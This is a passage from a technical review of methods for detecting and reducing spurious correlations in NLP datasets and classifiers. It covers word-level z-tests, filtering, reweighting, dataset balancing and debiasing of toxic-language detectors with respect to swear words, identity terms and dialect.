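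*UNMASK* (2026) first searches the data for attributes of a text that correlate with its label, then tests which of them causally affect a trained classifier. A classifier may use only some of the correlations in its training data. AFLite does not test which ones the main model uses, so it can delete examples because of a pattern that the model would not have used.

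## Filtering and reweighting by word statistics and other feature lists

A developer can specify a family of features, such as all the words in the vocabulary, without identifying a particular bias in advance, and use a statistical test to find the features associated with a label. This requires less knowledge than building a detector for negation or overlap. Unlike AFLite, it also produces a readable list of suspect features.

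### Testing every word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test each word with a z-statistic, which measures how far the word's labels depart from what chance would produce:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the expected share if the word carried no information about the label. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so p₀ is 1/3.

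The word "nobody" occurs in 2,381 SNLI training examples. Serrano, Dodge and Smith, in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, report that 2,368 of these are contradictions, so p̂ is 0.9945. The denominator is 0.00966, which gives

z = (0.9945 − 0.3333) / 0.00966 ≈ 68.4

Among SNLI's 28,000 distinct words, some will appear correlated with a label by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their 1% significance level by the number of words, which sets the threshold at a z-score of about 5. The table compares "nobody" with two made-up words.

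| Word | Occurrences | Share with the label | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5% | 68.4 |
| Rare word | 3 | 100% | 2.4 |
| Common word | 100,000 | 35% | 11.2 |

Ranking words only by the share of their examples that have a given label can put a rare word first and miss a common one. In SNLI, the words with the highest z-statistics for "neutral" are "for" and "to", perhaps because they introduce the purpose clauses that workers added to neutral hypotheses.

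The number of flagged words depends on the dataset's size as well as the strength of its biases, because z grows with the square root of *n*. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't weaken the biases. Gardner and colleagues model a two-label task in which annotators discard a share *r* of the examples where a word appears with the "wrong" label. The word then has its favoured label in 1/(2 − r) of cases. If *r* is 0.5, that is two thirds, however many examples the annotators write.

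The test has since become a routine check on new datasets. *CKBP v2* (2023), a test set for commonsense knowledge, reports that the test flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

To find out whether flagged words influence models, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics with the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was only 2.2 points. The researchers caution that single-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same word in a sentence.

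### Should any single word predict the label?

The test treats every departure from p₀ as a bias. Gardner and colleagues defend this strict standard for what they call competency problems, tasks in which no single feature should predict the label, and argue that language understanding is one of them. For example, "amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but a competent reader reads the whole sentence because the word can also be negated or sarcastic. They accept that a developer who only wants to classify real reviews accurately should use the word, but their premise concerns data meant to show whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

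One objection is that a single feature can legitimately settle the answer. Gardner and colleagues find such a case when they apply the test to deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or the noun. After the verb "have", a phrase beginning with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun, and they say that this is not an artefact. They also concede that what counts as a "simple" feature is somewhat arbitrary.

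The assumption is easier to accept for NLI, because the label describes a relation between two sentences and a single word gives little evidence about that relation. Serrano and colleagues apply the assumption only to NLI and duplicate-question detection.

### Generating new data and filtering it

Balancing a word like "nobody" by deleting examples wastes data. Only 13 examples with the word are not contradictions, so a developer could keep just six or seven of the 2,368 that are. Gardner and colleagues call removing whole examples because of one feature "somewhat unsatisfying", although they found that filtering can work. The ambiguous SNLI examples selected with a data map contained far fewer flagged words than a random sample of the same size.

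In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues generate new examples to replace the ones they reject. They fine-tune the language model GPT-2 to produce a premise, a label and a hypothesis, and penalise it for hypotheses that fit the wrong label. They then remove pairs to whose label a RoBERTa model trained on the original data assigns low confidence. Most of the removed pairs were ungrammatical or mislabelled, but this step could also remove correct pairs that conflict with a bias RoBERTa has learned.

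The filter uses a list of features that should not predict the label:

- single words and pairs of adjacent words,
- the length of the hypothesis, alone and relative to the premise,
- word overlap between the sentences,
- the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT model.

The filter builds the new dataset batch by batch. Before each batch, it calculates z-statistics on the examples accepted so far and lists the most biased features for each label. It then rejects any new example that contains a feature on the list for its own label. For instance, it might reject a contradiction pair containing "nobody" but accept a neutral pair containing the same word.

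GPT-2 had learned SNLI's biases so well that the filter would have rejected about 85% of its output. The researchers therefore trained it further to imitate accepted examples and avoid the biased features of rejected ones.

They combined the data in several ways. The augmented version keeps the original dataset and adds generated examples that don't contain its biased features. The sequential version filters the original dataset first. The table gives results for BERT. Models in the SNLI columns were trained on versions of SNLI, and those in the other columns on versions of MNLI.

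| Training data | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 75.9% | 54.4% |
| Augmented | 90.7% | 81.8% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Sequential | 88.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 79.2% | 67.7% |

The sequential version raises accuracy on HANS by 13.3 points but lowers it on both ordinary test sets. The augmented version improves accuracy less on the challenge sets but doesn't lower it on the ordinary ones. For MNLI, both versions have about 744,000 examples, so the difference on HANS is not due to size. It may partly be due to chance, since the standard deviation over five runs was 5.9 points for the augmented version and 3.5 for the sequential one.

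The 13.3-point gain is large partly because the baseline is eight points lower than the one in Clark and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, the product of experts reached almost the same final score as the sequential version. Stronger models gained less; RoBERTa-large, for example, rose from 75.7% to 78.7% with the augmented data.

Filtering can also be combined with product-of-experts training. Using this training method, BERT scored 82.9% on SNLI-hard when trained on the original data and 84.5% when trained on the sequential data. On HANS, the method's score was 63.4% with the original MNLI data and 68.8% with the augmented version.

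HANS and the hard test sets measure biases that the developers had named, because word overlap and the hypothesis-only prediction are both on the feature list. Wu and colleagues also used a broader suite of seven adversarial tests. The sequential version raised the suite's average score from 71.2% to 75.4%, but raised its stress test score only from 69.2% to 69.3%.

### Balanced words, biased models

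Serrano and colleagues avoid generated text, which may contain new artefacts, and reweight the existing examples instead. They search for a set of example weights that gives every label an equal share of the total weight for each word. For a three-label dataset and the word "nobody", this means

weight of contradictions = weight of neutral pairs = weight of entailed pairs = 1/3 of the total

The search covers every word that occurs at least 100 times, except a few that never appear with one of the labels. No set of weights balances thousands of words exactly, so the method minimises the squared deviations from balance. The table shows the average deviation before and after reweighting, both for these words and for 200 random bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) that the method did not try to balance.

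| Dataset | Words balanced | Words, before | Words, after | Bigrams, before | Bigrams, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The method reduced the imbalance of single words by about 70% on QNLI and QQP but only 30% on SNLI. On MNLI, where word bias was already low, it made the imbalance worse, so the researchers did not train models on the reweighted version.

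They then looked for bias in RoBERTa-large models trained on the other three datasets. For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with it and split the test examples containing these words by whether they had the word's usual label. A model without the bias should be equally accurate on both groups. A permutation test gives the probability of an accuracy gap at least as large as the observed one if the model's errors fell at random.

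After reweighting, this probability was still below 10⁻¹³ for all three SNLI models and at most 0.000012 for the QQP models. It had been even lower before reweighting, so the evidence of bias weakened but remained very strong. Only the QNLI models showed no clear evidence of bias after reweighting, and they had shown little before. To rule out pretraining as the cause, the researchers trained smaller networks from scratch, which were biased on all three datasets even with reweighted data.

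These probabilities measure the strength of the evidence for bias, not the size of the bias, so even a small gap can be highly significant if the test set is large. The gap may also have other causes, since examples with unusual labels may be harder or more often mislabelled. Serrano and colleagues raise the issue of label quality in the training data, using the word "favorite" as an example. SNLI's photo captions rarely reveal what someone's favourite thing is, so a hypothesis with this word is nearly always neutral, and the few exceptions may be poor examples.

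They also suggest that reweighting fails because it adds no variety. To balance "nobody", its 13 unusual examples would need, on average, about 364 times the weight of its contradictions, but the model would still see only 13 different unusual sentence pairs. Any bigram in one of those pairs would also become strongly tied to that pair's label, which could explain why the bigrams became less balanced. A model could then relearn much of the original word bias through bigrams.

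Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the existing training data may not be enough to remove bias from models. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because a model can gain accuracy on a challenge set and still keep part of the bias. But generated data adds the variety that reweighting lacks, and Wu and colleagues' filter also covers bigrams. Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch between data and models for toxic language.

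### How far should balancing go?

If balancing words leaves bias in word pairs, a developer could balance the pairs as well. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this leads to a dead end. They start from a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

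Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' requirement. But balancing single words does not stop a model from memorising that "very good" is positive, and the model will then misjudge "not very good".

Balancing the pairs too would require a negative example of "very good" for every positive one. If the data contains only two-word phrases, each phrase would have to appear equally often with both labels, leaving nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue more generally that if the longest text in a dataset has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* features removes all learnable signal. They leave open whether some level of balancing removes every spurious correlation while keeping enough signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

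Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a developer should want such a dataset. Readers constantly rely on default assumptions: an elephant is taller than a zebra, people are happy to receive a gift, and a question about "the president" means the current one. Each assumption fails in some contexts, so it counts as spurious under a strict definition. A model trained on data that balances these assumptions out would have no sensible answer when the context is missing. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving models richer context, letting them abstain or ask for clarification, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

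The impossibility result applies only when balancing is taken to the extreme, and it assumes that the developer can't add longer texts afterward. A longer text such as "not very good" supplies a correctly labelled negative example containing "very good". Wu and colleagues balanced words and bigrams, and their augmented dataset improved accuracy on both ordinary MNLI and the hard version, so balancing at that level did not remove more useful signal than they added.

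The argument about default assumptions is also weaker for some tasks than for others. A model may need to know that elephants are tall, but NLI doesn't require it to assume that "sleeping" signals a contradiction. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, but they object to the goal of removing all of them.

### Checking which features the classifier uses

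A developer could avoid some unnecessary balancing by first finding out which correlations a classifier relies on. *UNMASK*, released in August 2026, does this with a sample of 5,000 training examples, and uses a language model to propose the features:

1. GPT-4o receives examples in batches of 40, without labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any input.
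2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. The pipeline merges near-duplicates.
3. Statistical tests keep patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision go forward.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label.
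5. The classifier processes the original and edited examples. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three points and the fall is statistically significant.

Of the 625 patterns proposed for MNLI, 172 were distinct and worked, and ten of those were kept in the final set. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa used six. The table shows some of the ten, with the average fall in probability for BERT.

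| Pattern | Associated label | Fall, in points | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 6.8 | Yes | No |
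| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 7.4 | No | No |

Of the ten patterns, the one in the last row had the strongest association with its label. The researchers cite it as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. But BERT may well use this pattern too. The 7.4-point fall for this pattern is close to the one for negation, and the test used only 27 examples. The researchers estimate that a test that small had a 34% chance of detecting the effect.

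When an example contains several of the patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them all, so the measured drop is an upper bound on how much any one pattern contributes. A human reviewer judged that the original label was still correct for 45 of 50 edited NLI pairs.

For sentiment, the statistical tests selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible", but BERT used none of the 13 patterns that the researchers could test. The researchers explain that such words express the sentiment the classifier has to detect. This supports the objection that a word can legitimately predict a label. It doesn't fully answer Gardner and colleagues' concern about "amazing", because removing a positive word from a review that remains positive doesn't show what the model would do with the same word in a negative review.

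The researchers then trained new models to rely less on the patterns that each classifier used. A product of experts with extra weighting gave the best result on HANS, raising BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% while lowering its MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. The baseline was unusually low, as it was in Wu and colleagues' experiments. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT still scored only 19% on non-entailed pairs for the subsequence version of the overlap rule. The researchers report accuracy above 97% on entailed pairs, but their other scores imply about 93% for this model.

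They also tested the method on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. Retraining only BERT's final layer on groups of examples balanced with the discovered patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Simple word statistics, passed through the same statistical tests, gave 68.2%. With the product of experts, word statistics alone reached 69.3%, higher than the 66.0% for the discovered patterns.

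GPT-4o can only propose patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. It also has to find a pattern within 40 examples. The prompt suggests looking at words, text structure and comparisons between the two sentences, which is where researchers had already found the standard NLI biases. GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of those biases. Its rediscovery of overlap and negation is therefore weak evidence that it would find a bias nobody has described.

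Later stages can reject a pattern but can't add one that GPT-4o missed. On CivilComments, the final ten patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities that the dataset's annotators marked, including religious and racial groups. The two they didn't cover were "male" and "female".

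## Both approaches compared on toxic language detection

Most of the evidence so far comes from sentence pairs that crowdworkers wrote for the datasets, and few of the experiments test both approaches on the same data. Zhou and colleagues tested both on toxic language detection. They used the learned-mixin for biases they had named in advance, and used AFLite and data maps to filter the data without naming any biases.

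### Tweets, word lists and dialects

The dataset contains 86,000 English tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. Annotators judged 32,000 of them hateful or abusive, which Zhou and colleagues combined into one "toxic" label, and 54,000 neither. They sorted suspect words into three lists:

- **Identity terms**, such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim", which are harmless in themselves but common in hateful posts.
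- **Possibly offensive identity terms**, mainly slurs, including some that the targeted groups have reclaimed.
- **Swear words**, which are not tied to any group and can also express closeness or emphasis.

An existing dialect detector, trained on 60 million tweets, estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English, white-aligned English, a Hispanic variety or something else.

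The main model was RoBERTa-large. The bias-only model counted swear words in one learned-mixin version, counted words from all three lists in another, and used the dialect probabilities in a third. The researchers dropped the versions for each identity list alone because those bias-only models reached only 63% and 67% accuracy, compared with about 63% for always answering "non-toxic".

AFLite and the data maps each kept 33% of the training tweets, with the original proportion of toxic ones. A random third served as a control.

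The main measure of bias is the false positive rate, the share of non-toxic tweets that a classifier flags as toxic:

false positive rate = non-toxic tweets flagged / all non-toxic tweets

Zhou and colleagues calculate it separately for the tweets that contain words from each list. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy, all tweets | False positives, swear words | False positives, identity terms |
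|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all data | 94.2% ± 0.0 | 64.7% ± 0.8 | 10.2% ± 1.3 |
| Learned-mixin, swear words | 89.7% ± 1.5 | 43.7% ± 3.1 | 14.0% ± 1.5 |
| Learned-mixin, all three lists | 90.4% ± 0.7 | 44.6% ± 1.5 | 11.2% ± 1.7 |
| Random third | 94.1% ± 0.1 | 67.2% ± 0.6 | 9.3% ± 0.7 |
| AFLite third | 93.9% ± 0.1 | 68.0% ± 3.4 | 11.3% ± 1.1 |
| Ambiguous third | 94.3% ± 0.1 | 64.4% ± 1.4 | 7.4% ± 1.0 |
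| Hard-to-learn third | 94.5% ± 0.0 | 62.0% ± 1.1 | 6.3% ± 0.9 |
| Easy-to-learn third | 94.0% ± 0.1 | 60.3% ± 3.8 | 5.9% ± 0.7 |

### The price of ignoring swear words

Changing the training objective to correct for swear words as a known bias lowers the false positive rate on text containing them by 21 points, far more than any filter does, but also lowers accuracy by 4.5 points. Training only on the third of the data that is hardest to learn slightly improves accuracy and lowers the same false positive rate by less than three points. Filtering with AFLite does no better than deleting examples at random.

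The accuracy loss looks worse when counted in tweets. The test set has 3,236 tweets with swear words, and the reported percentages are consistent with 205 of them being non-toxic. The learned-mixin therefore reduces false positives from about 133 to 90. But the F1 score on these tweets falls from 97.3 to 87.9, which implies that the learned-mixin misses almost 600 toxic tweets, while the ordinary model misses about 30. For each false positive it avoids, it misses roughly 13 more tweets that annotators called toxic.

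About 94% of the test tweets with swear words are labelled toxic, so a model that ignores these words loses a lot of evidence. Like "amazing" in a film review, a swear word doesn't determine the label, but a developer who wants to catch abuse has good reason to use it.

Discounting swear words helps models detect abuse that contains few or no swear words. Zhou and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 handwritten sentences, including 300 that were toxic but had hardly any swear words, such as an insult about how French cheesemakers smell. Both learned-mixin versions detected toxicity better than the ordinary model, but the filtered models did not. All the models did poorly, though. The filtered models were also trained on only a third of the data.

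### What happened to identity terms

The learned-mixin model trained to rely less on swear words had no information about identity terms, and it flagged harmless tweets containing those terms more often than the ordinary model did. The percentages are consistent with a total of 293 such tweets, which would mean about 41 false positives, compared with about 30 for the ordinary model. Training on only the hard-to-learn third of the data reduced the number to about 18.

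The rate may have increased because a model discouraged from using swear words relies more on other words that often occur in abuse. But adding the identity terms to the bias-only model's list did not bring the rate below the ordinary model's either. Identity terms appear in only 4.4% of the training tweets, so a bias-only model that counts all three lists probably learns mostly about swear words.

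Part of the improvement from training on the hard-to-learn third comes from flagging fewer tweets, both toxic and non-toxic. On tweets with identity terms, the model wrongly flags about 12 fewer non-toxic tweets, but its F1 score is 89.5, compared with 89.8 for ordinary training, which implies that it misses about 44 toxic tweets instead of 33. The standard deviations in the table only measure variation between training runs, and with so few tweets, a different test set could easily change the rates by a point or two.

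The results for possibly offensive identity terms are almost meaningless because they seem to rest on only 14 non-toxic tweets. The false positive rate is 85.7% for most models, which would be 12 of 14 tweets, and 71.4% for the learned-mixin with all three lists, which would be 10 of 14. Two models have a rate of 83.3%, which would be the average of two runs with 12 tweets flagged and one with 11. The improvement of 14 points would therefore be a difference of two tweets. Zhou and colleagues write that both learned-mixin versions greatly reduced this rate, but their table shows no change for the version trained against swear words.

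### Why did the easy examples help?

The model trained on the easy-to-learn third of the data has the lowest false positive rates of all the filtered models for both swear words and identity terms, even though this subset ought to make a model more biased. Swear words have a correlation of 0.77 with the toxic label in the subset, compared with 0.67 in the full data and 0.58 in the hard-to-learn third. The correlation for identity terms is also higher than in the full data.

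It achieves this partly by missing more abuse. Its F1 score on tweets with identity terms is only 86.8, which implies that it misses about 59 of 309 toxic tweets, against 33 for the ordinary model. The false positive rate alone can't show whether a model handles identity terms better or just flags fewer tweets.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that wrong labels also contribute. They discuss three test tweets whose labels they consider mistaken. In one, the writer wishes they were less annoying, using the words "even piss myself off", and annotators called it toxic, perhaps because of one word. Annotators called the other two non-toxic, overlooking hostility towards white people in one and a suggestion to attack religious fundamentalists in the other. The model trained on easy examples agreed with the annotators on all three, and the one trained on hard examples disagreed on all three. Two of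 the second model's predictions therefore counted as false positives, although the researchers consider them right. These examples show that a model can score better by repeating annotators' mistakes, though three are too few to show how often this happens.

### Dialect and the author's race

For tweets in African American English, the ordinary model's false positive rate was 16.8%. The learned-mixin with a dialect-based bias-only model lowered it only to 16.1%, and AFLite left it unchanged. Training on the hard-to-learn third of the data gave the lowest rate, 13.7%. Training on the easy-to-learn third raised the rate to 19.5%, as expected, since dialect and toxicity are more strongly correlated in that third.

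Dialect is only a proxy for race, so the researchers also ran the models on 12,000 tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the researchers compared the share of each group's tweets that a model flagged, assuming that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. The ordinary model flagged 7.2% of tweets by white authors and 12.6% by African American authors, a gap of 5.4 points. Training on the hard-to-learn third of the data left the gap at 5.3 points, despite lowering the false positive rate on dialect. Filtering with AFLite reduced the gap to 4.3 points, but training on a random third already reduced it to 5.0.

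*How AI Fails* (2025) found that this kind of disparity persists in toxic-bert, a widely used public toxicity classifier. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for 10,000 tweets in African American English as for 10,000 in standard American English. Some of that difference could come from the tweets' content rather than their dialect, because the comparison doesn't separate harmless tweets from abusive ones.

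### Later methods on the same tweets

Two later groups tried to keep the accuracy that the learned-mixin had lost. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, trained a component that selects words from a tweet. Two classifiers then predict toxicity from only those words, and one also receives the tweet's group, either its dialect or the word list it matches. If the extra information improves the prediction, the loss penalises the selection. This encourages the component to leave out words that indicate toxicity in one group but not in another.

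With RoBERTa-base, the method lowered false positives on identity terms from 8.4% to 3.4%, while F1 on the whole test set fell only from 91.7 to 91.0. Using dialects as groups lowered the dialect false positive rate from 16.9% to 14.0%, but using the word lists to define groups raised it to 19.6%. Deleting every listed word from the tweets raised false positives on identity terms to 18.3%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that no list can include every word that carries the bias, so the model still learns it from the words that remain.

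*Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates the useful influence of suspect words from their misleading influence. The model makes predictions from the sentence, from any words on a list of suspect words, and from the two combined. At test time it subtracts the contribution of the listed words alone but keeps the combined contribution, so a swear word can still affect the prediction in context. With RoBERTa-large, accuracy was 94.2%, about the same as with ordinary training. False positives fell to 58.5% for swear words and 3.8% for identity terms.

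Both methods do less well on identity terms than these rates suggest. Chuang and colleagues' word-list version lowered F1 on tweets with identity terms from 90.1 to 85.5. Lu and colleagues' method scored 86.7, three points below Zhou and colleagues' ordinary model. Like the model trained on easy examples, these models avoid false positives partly by missing more abuse.

Lu and colleagues also retrained the learned-mixin. Their version reached 91.7% accuracy, with false positive rates of 56.1% for swear words and 6.9% for identity terms. Zhou and colleagues' version with all three lists had reduced the rate for swear words much more but raised the rate for identity terms. The harm to identity terms may therefore depend on how researchers implement the method, at least when those terms are on the list.

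*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, reran these methods on the same tweets and on two smaller datasets, and its results give more reason for caution. For tweets attributed to Black users, the false positive rate on the Founta data was 11.5% with ordinary training, 7.5% with the learned-mixin and 5.8% with AFLite. But training on a random third of the data also gave 5.8%, and the results match AFLite's in every column of the table. Either someone copied a row by mistake or AFLite's selection made no difference. Zhou and colleagues had found almost no benefit from random deletion, so the two studies' results also conflict on the effect of dataset size.

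The learned-mixin left the rate at 2.4% on one of the smaller datasets and raised it from 0.9% to 30.8% on the other. Zhou and colleagues had also found that debiasing failed on the second dataset, whose creators collected tweets by searching for swear words and slurs. Iftimie and Zinn (2020) likewise found, in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, that how well debiasing reduces dialect bias depends heavily on how researchers build the training data.

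Methods that don't require naming the bias in advance have done better on the CivilComments dataset. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In results listed by Li and colleagues, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.1% to 69.3% and lowered average accuracy from 92.3% to 91.1%. Each group combines a toxicity label with an identity mentioned in the comment, so this measure also depends on the annotators' labels being correct.

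### Why wrong labels defeat both approaches

Suppose an annotator mistakes a friendly greeting in African American English for abuse. A modified training objective can reduce the influence of this example, and a filter can delete it, but neither will teach the model that the greeting is harmless. The model can only learn that from similar greetings with the right label, and if annotators misread most of them, either approach has few to emphasise.

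As in NLI, both approaches can emphasise mislabelled examples as well as useful exceptions. Most labels in SNLI are correct, but labelling errors in toxicity data can follow the same social pattern as the bias.

The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its probable dialect. It also covers a study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

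The test set can contain the same labeling mistakes. If the friendly greeting is labeled toxic there, the tweet is excluded from the false positive rate, and a model that has learned to classify the greeting as non-toxic loses accuracy.

### Changing the labels instead

Zhou and colleagues therefore tried correcting the training labels. They gave GPT-3 a few examples and had it translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a toxicity classifier judged its translation non-toxic, they changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. This relabeled 954 tweets, about 12% of the African American English tweets that had been labeled toxic. They checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

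| Training | F1, all tweets | False positives, African American English | Gap between author groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Learned-mixin, dialect | 92.3 | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Hard-to-learn third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled data | 91.6 | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that debiasing a model trained on biased toxicity data is less effective than relabelling the data. The result for author race supports this best, since only relabelling reduced the gap by much more than random deletion did. On dialect, relabelling has only a slight advantage over training on the hard-to-learn third of the data. The percentages are consistent with the two models flagging about 50 and 54 of 394 non-toxic tweets in this dialect. The small loss in F1 is hard to interpret because the test labels were not corrected, so some of the loss may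 come from the model no longer repeating annotators' errors.

All the changes were from toxic to non-toxic and applied to one dialect, which alone would make a model flag that dialect less often. Changing 954 of these labels at random would have shown how much the translations contributed. The method also requires more knowledge of the bias than filtering does, because the developer has to know that dialect is the problem and be able to detect it.

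The researchers present the experiment as an illustration and warn against using it in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English in training, so its translations may be poor. Language models also sometimes produce toxic text, so a harmless tweet could look abusive after translation. The researchers recommend translations written by people, and annotators who speak the dialect or are experts in it.

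### How reliable is a second opinion?

Recent studies confirm that wrong labels are common in this field. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a model disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts from the HateXplain dataset. Two researchers reviewed these 597 posts and considered 335 of the labels problematic, which is about 17% of all the test posts. They did not review the posts on which the model and the labels agreed, so they would have missed any errors common to both.

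New annotators don't always agree on which labels are wrong. *Digital Guardians* (2025) had four experienced annotators relabel 91 comments from German newspaper sites. Each disagreed with 16 to 26 of the existing labels, but all four agreed that a label was wrong only five times. They also marked 18 to 45 comments as impossible to judge without more context. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), agreement among people relabelling hate speech was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.68 for stance and 0.71 for sentiment.

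Language models reduce the human work needed for relabelling. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses GPT-4o to relabel training examples that lead a classifier to make errors, because people could not recheck almost 108,000 posts at every round of training. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) uses language models to find and correct unreasonable labels, and reports that people preferred the corrected ones. However, on a dataset of reclaimed slurs, the method did noticeably worse when the writer belonged to the group that the slur refers to. Outsiders are most likely to misread these posts, and an automatic correction could repeat the original annotators' error.

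## What the methods cost in accuracy and coverage

A model that stops using a shortcut usually scores lower on ordinary test data, partly because the shortcut gives right answers there. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained BERT on MNLI with a product of experts to counter overlap bias. When they put the bias-only model back into the ensemble at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to the level of ordinary training, but the model again did poorly on HANS.

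The main model also learns less from down-weighted examples, even about things unrelated to the bias. Suppressing one bias can also leave others in place or strengthen them. Zhou and colleagues' model, trained not to rely on swear words, flagged more harmless tweets containing identity terms. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the other biases also help predict the labels in the test data.

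An objective aimed at a named bias is the most likely to miss other biases, because its bias-only model covers only what the developer described. It also discards useful evidence when the named feature is informative, as swear words are. A weak learner covers more biases, but it labels most of the training set correctly, so the objective discounts more examples that teach the task. Filtering discounts examples the most, because the main model never sees the ones it deletes. Human accuracy was ten points lower on the SNLI examples that AFLite kept, which suggests that many of the deleted examples were simply clear.

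A small loss can also mean that a method did not remove much bias, as was probably the case in Mathew's replication.

### Costs and gains side by side

The table shows changes from ordinary training in percentage points. The NLI rows with a named bias come from Clark and colleagues, the weak-learner rows from a later paper by the *Mind the Trade-off* researchers, and the toxicity rows from Zhou and colleagues.

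| Method | Ordinary test accuracy | Challenge measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, overlap named | −0.7 (MNLI) | +6.8 (HANS accuracy) |
| Product of experts, overlap named | −1.2 (MNLI) | +5.5 (HANS accuracy) |
| Reweighting, weak learner | −3.1 (MNLI) | +7.1 (HANS accuracy) |
| Product of experts, weak learner | −3.8 (MNLI) | +7.0 (HANS accuracy) |
| Learned-mixin, swear words named | −4.5 (tweets) | −21.0 (false positives, swear words) |
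| Hard-to-learn third of the data | +0.3 (tweets) | −2.7 (false positives, swear words) |

The toxicity rows can't be ranked against the NLI rows, because a model can lower its false positive rate just by flagging fewer tweets, while answering "entailment" less often isn't enough to raise its HANS score. The 21-point fall also corresponds to only about 43 tweets, compared with about 2,000 sentence pairs for 6.8 points on HANS. And a swear word is much better evidence of toxicity than shared words are of entailment, so a model loses more by ignoring it.

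Small differences between the NLI rows don't mean much either. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, reran the published code for several methods and found large discrepancies with the reported scores. The end-to-end product of experts by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained 0.8 points on HANS instead of the reported 4.4, and their focal loss gained 3.3 instead of 7.4. The rerun more closely reproduced the accuracy loss from using a weak learner. Sanh and colleagues' product of experts lost 3.6 points on MNLI and gained 5.2 on HANS.

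### Lowering confidence instead of discounting examples

Annealing and adding an ordinary loss recover some accuracy by letting the main model learn a little of the shortcut again. Confidence regularisation instead trains the main model to match the flattened probabilities of an ordinarily trained teacher. Utama and colleagues flatten them with this formula:

target(k) = p_teacher(k)^(1 − β) / Σ_j p_teacher(j)^(1 − β)

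Here β is the probability that a bias-only model gives to the true label.

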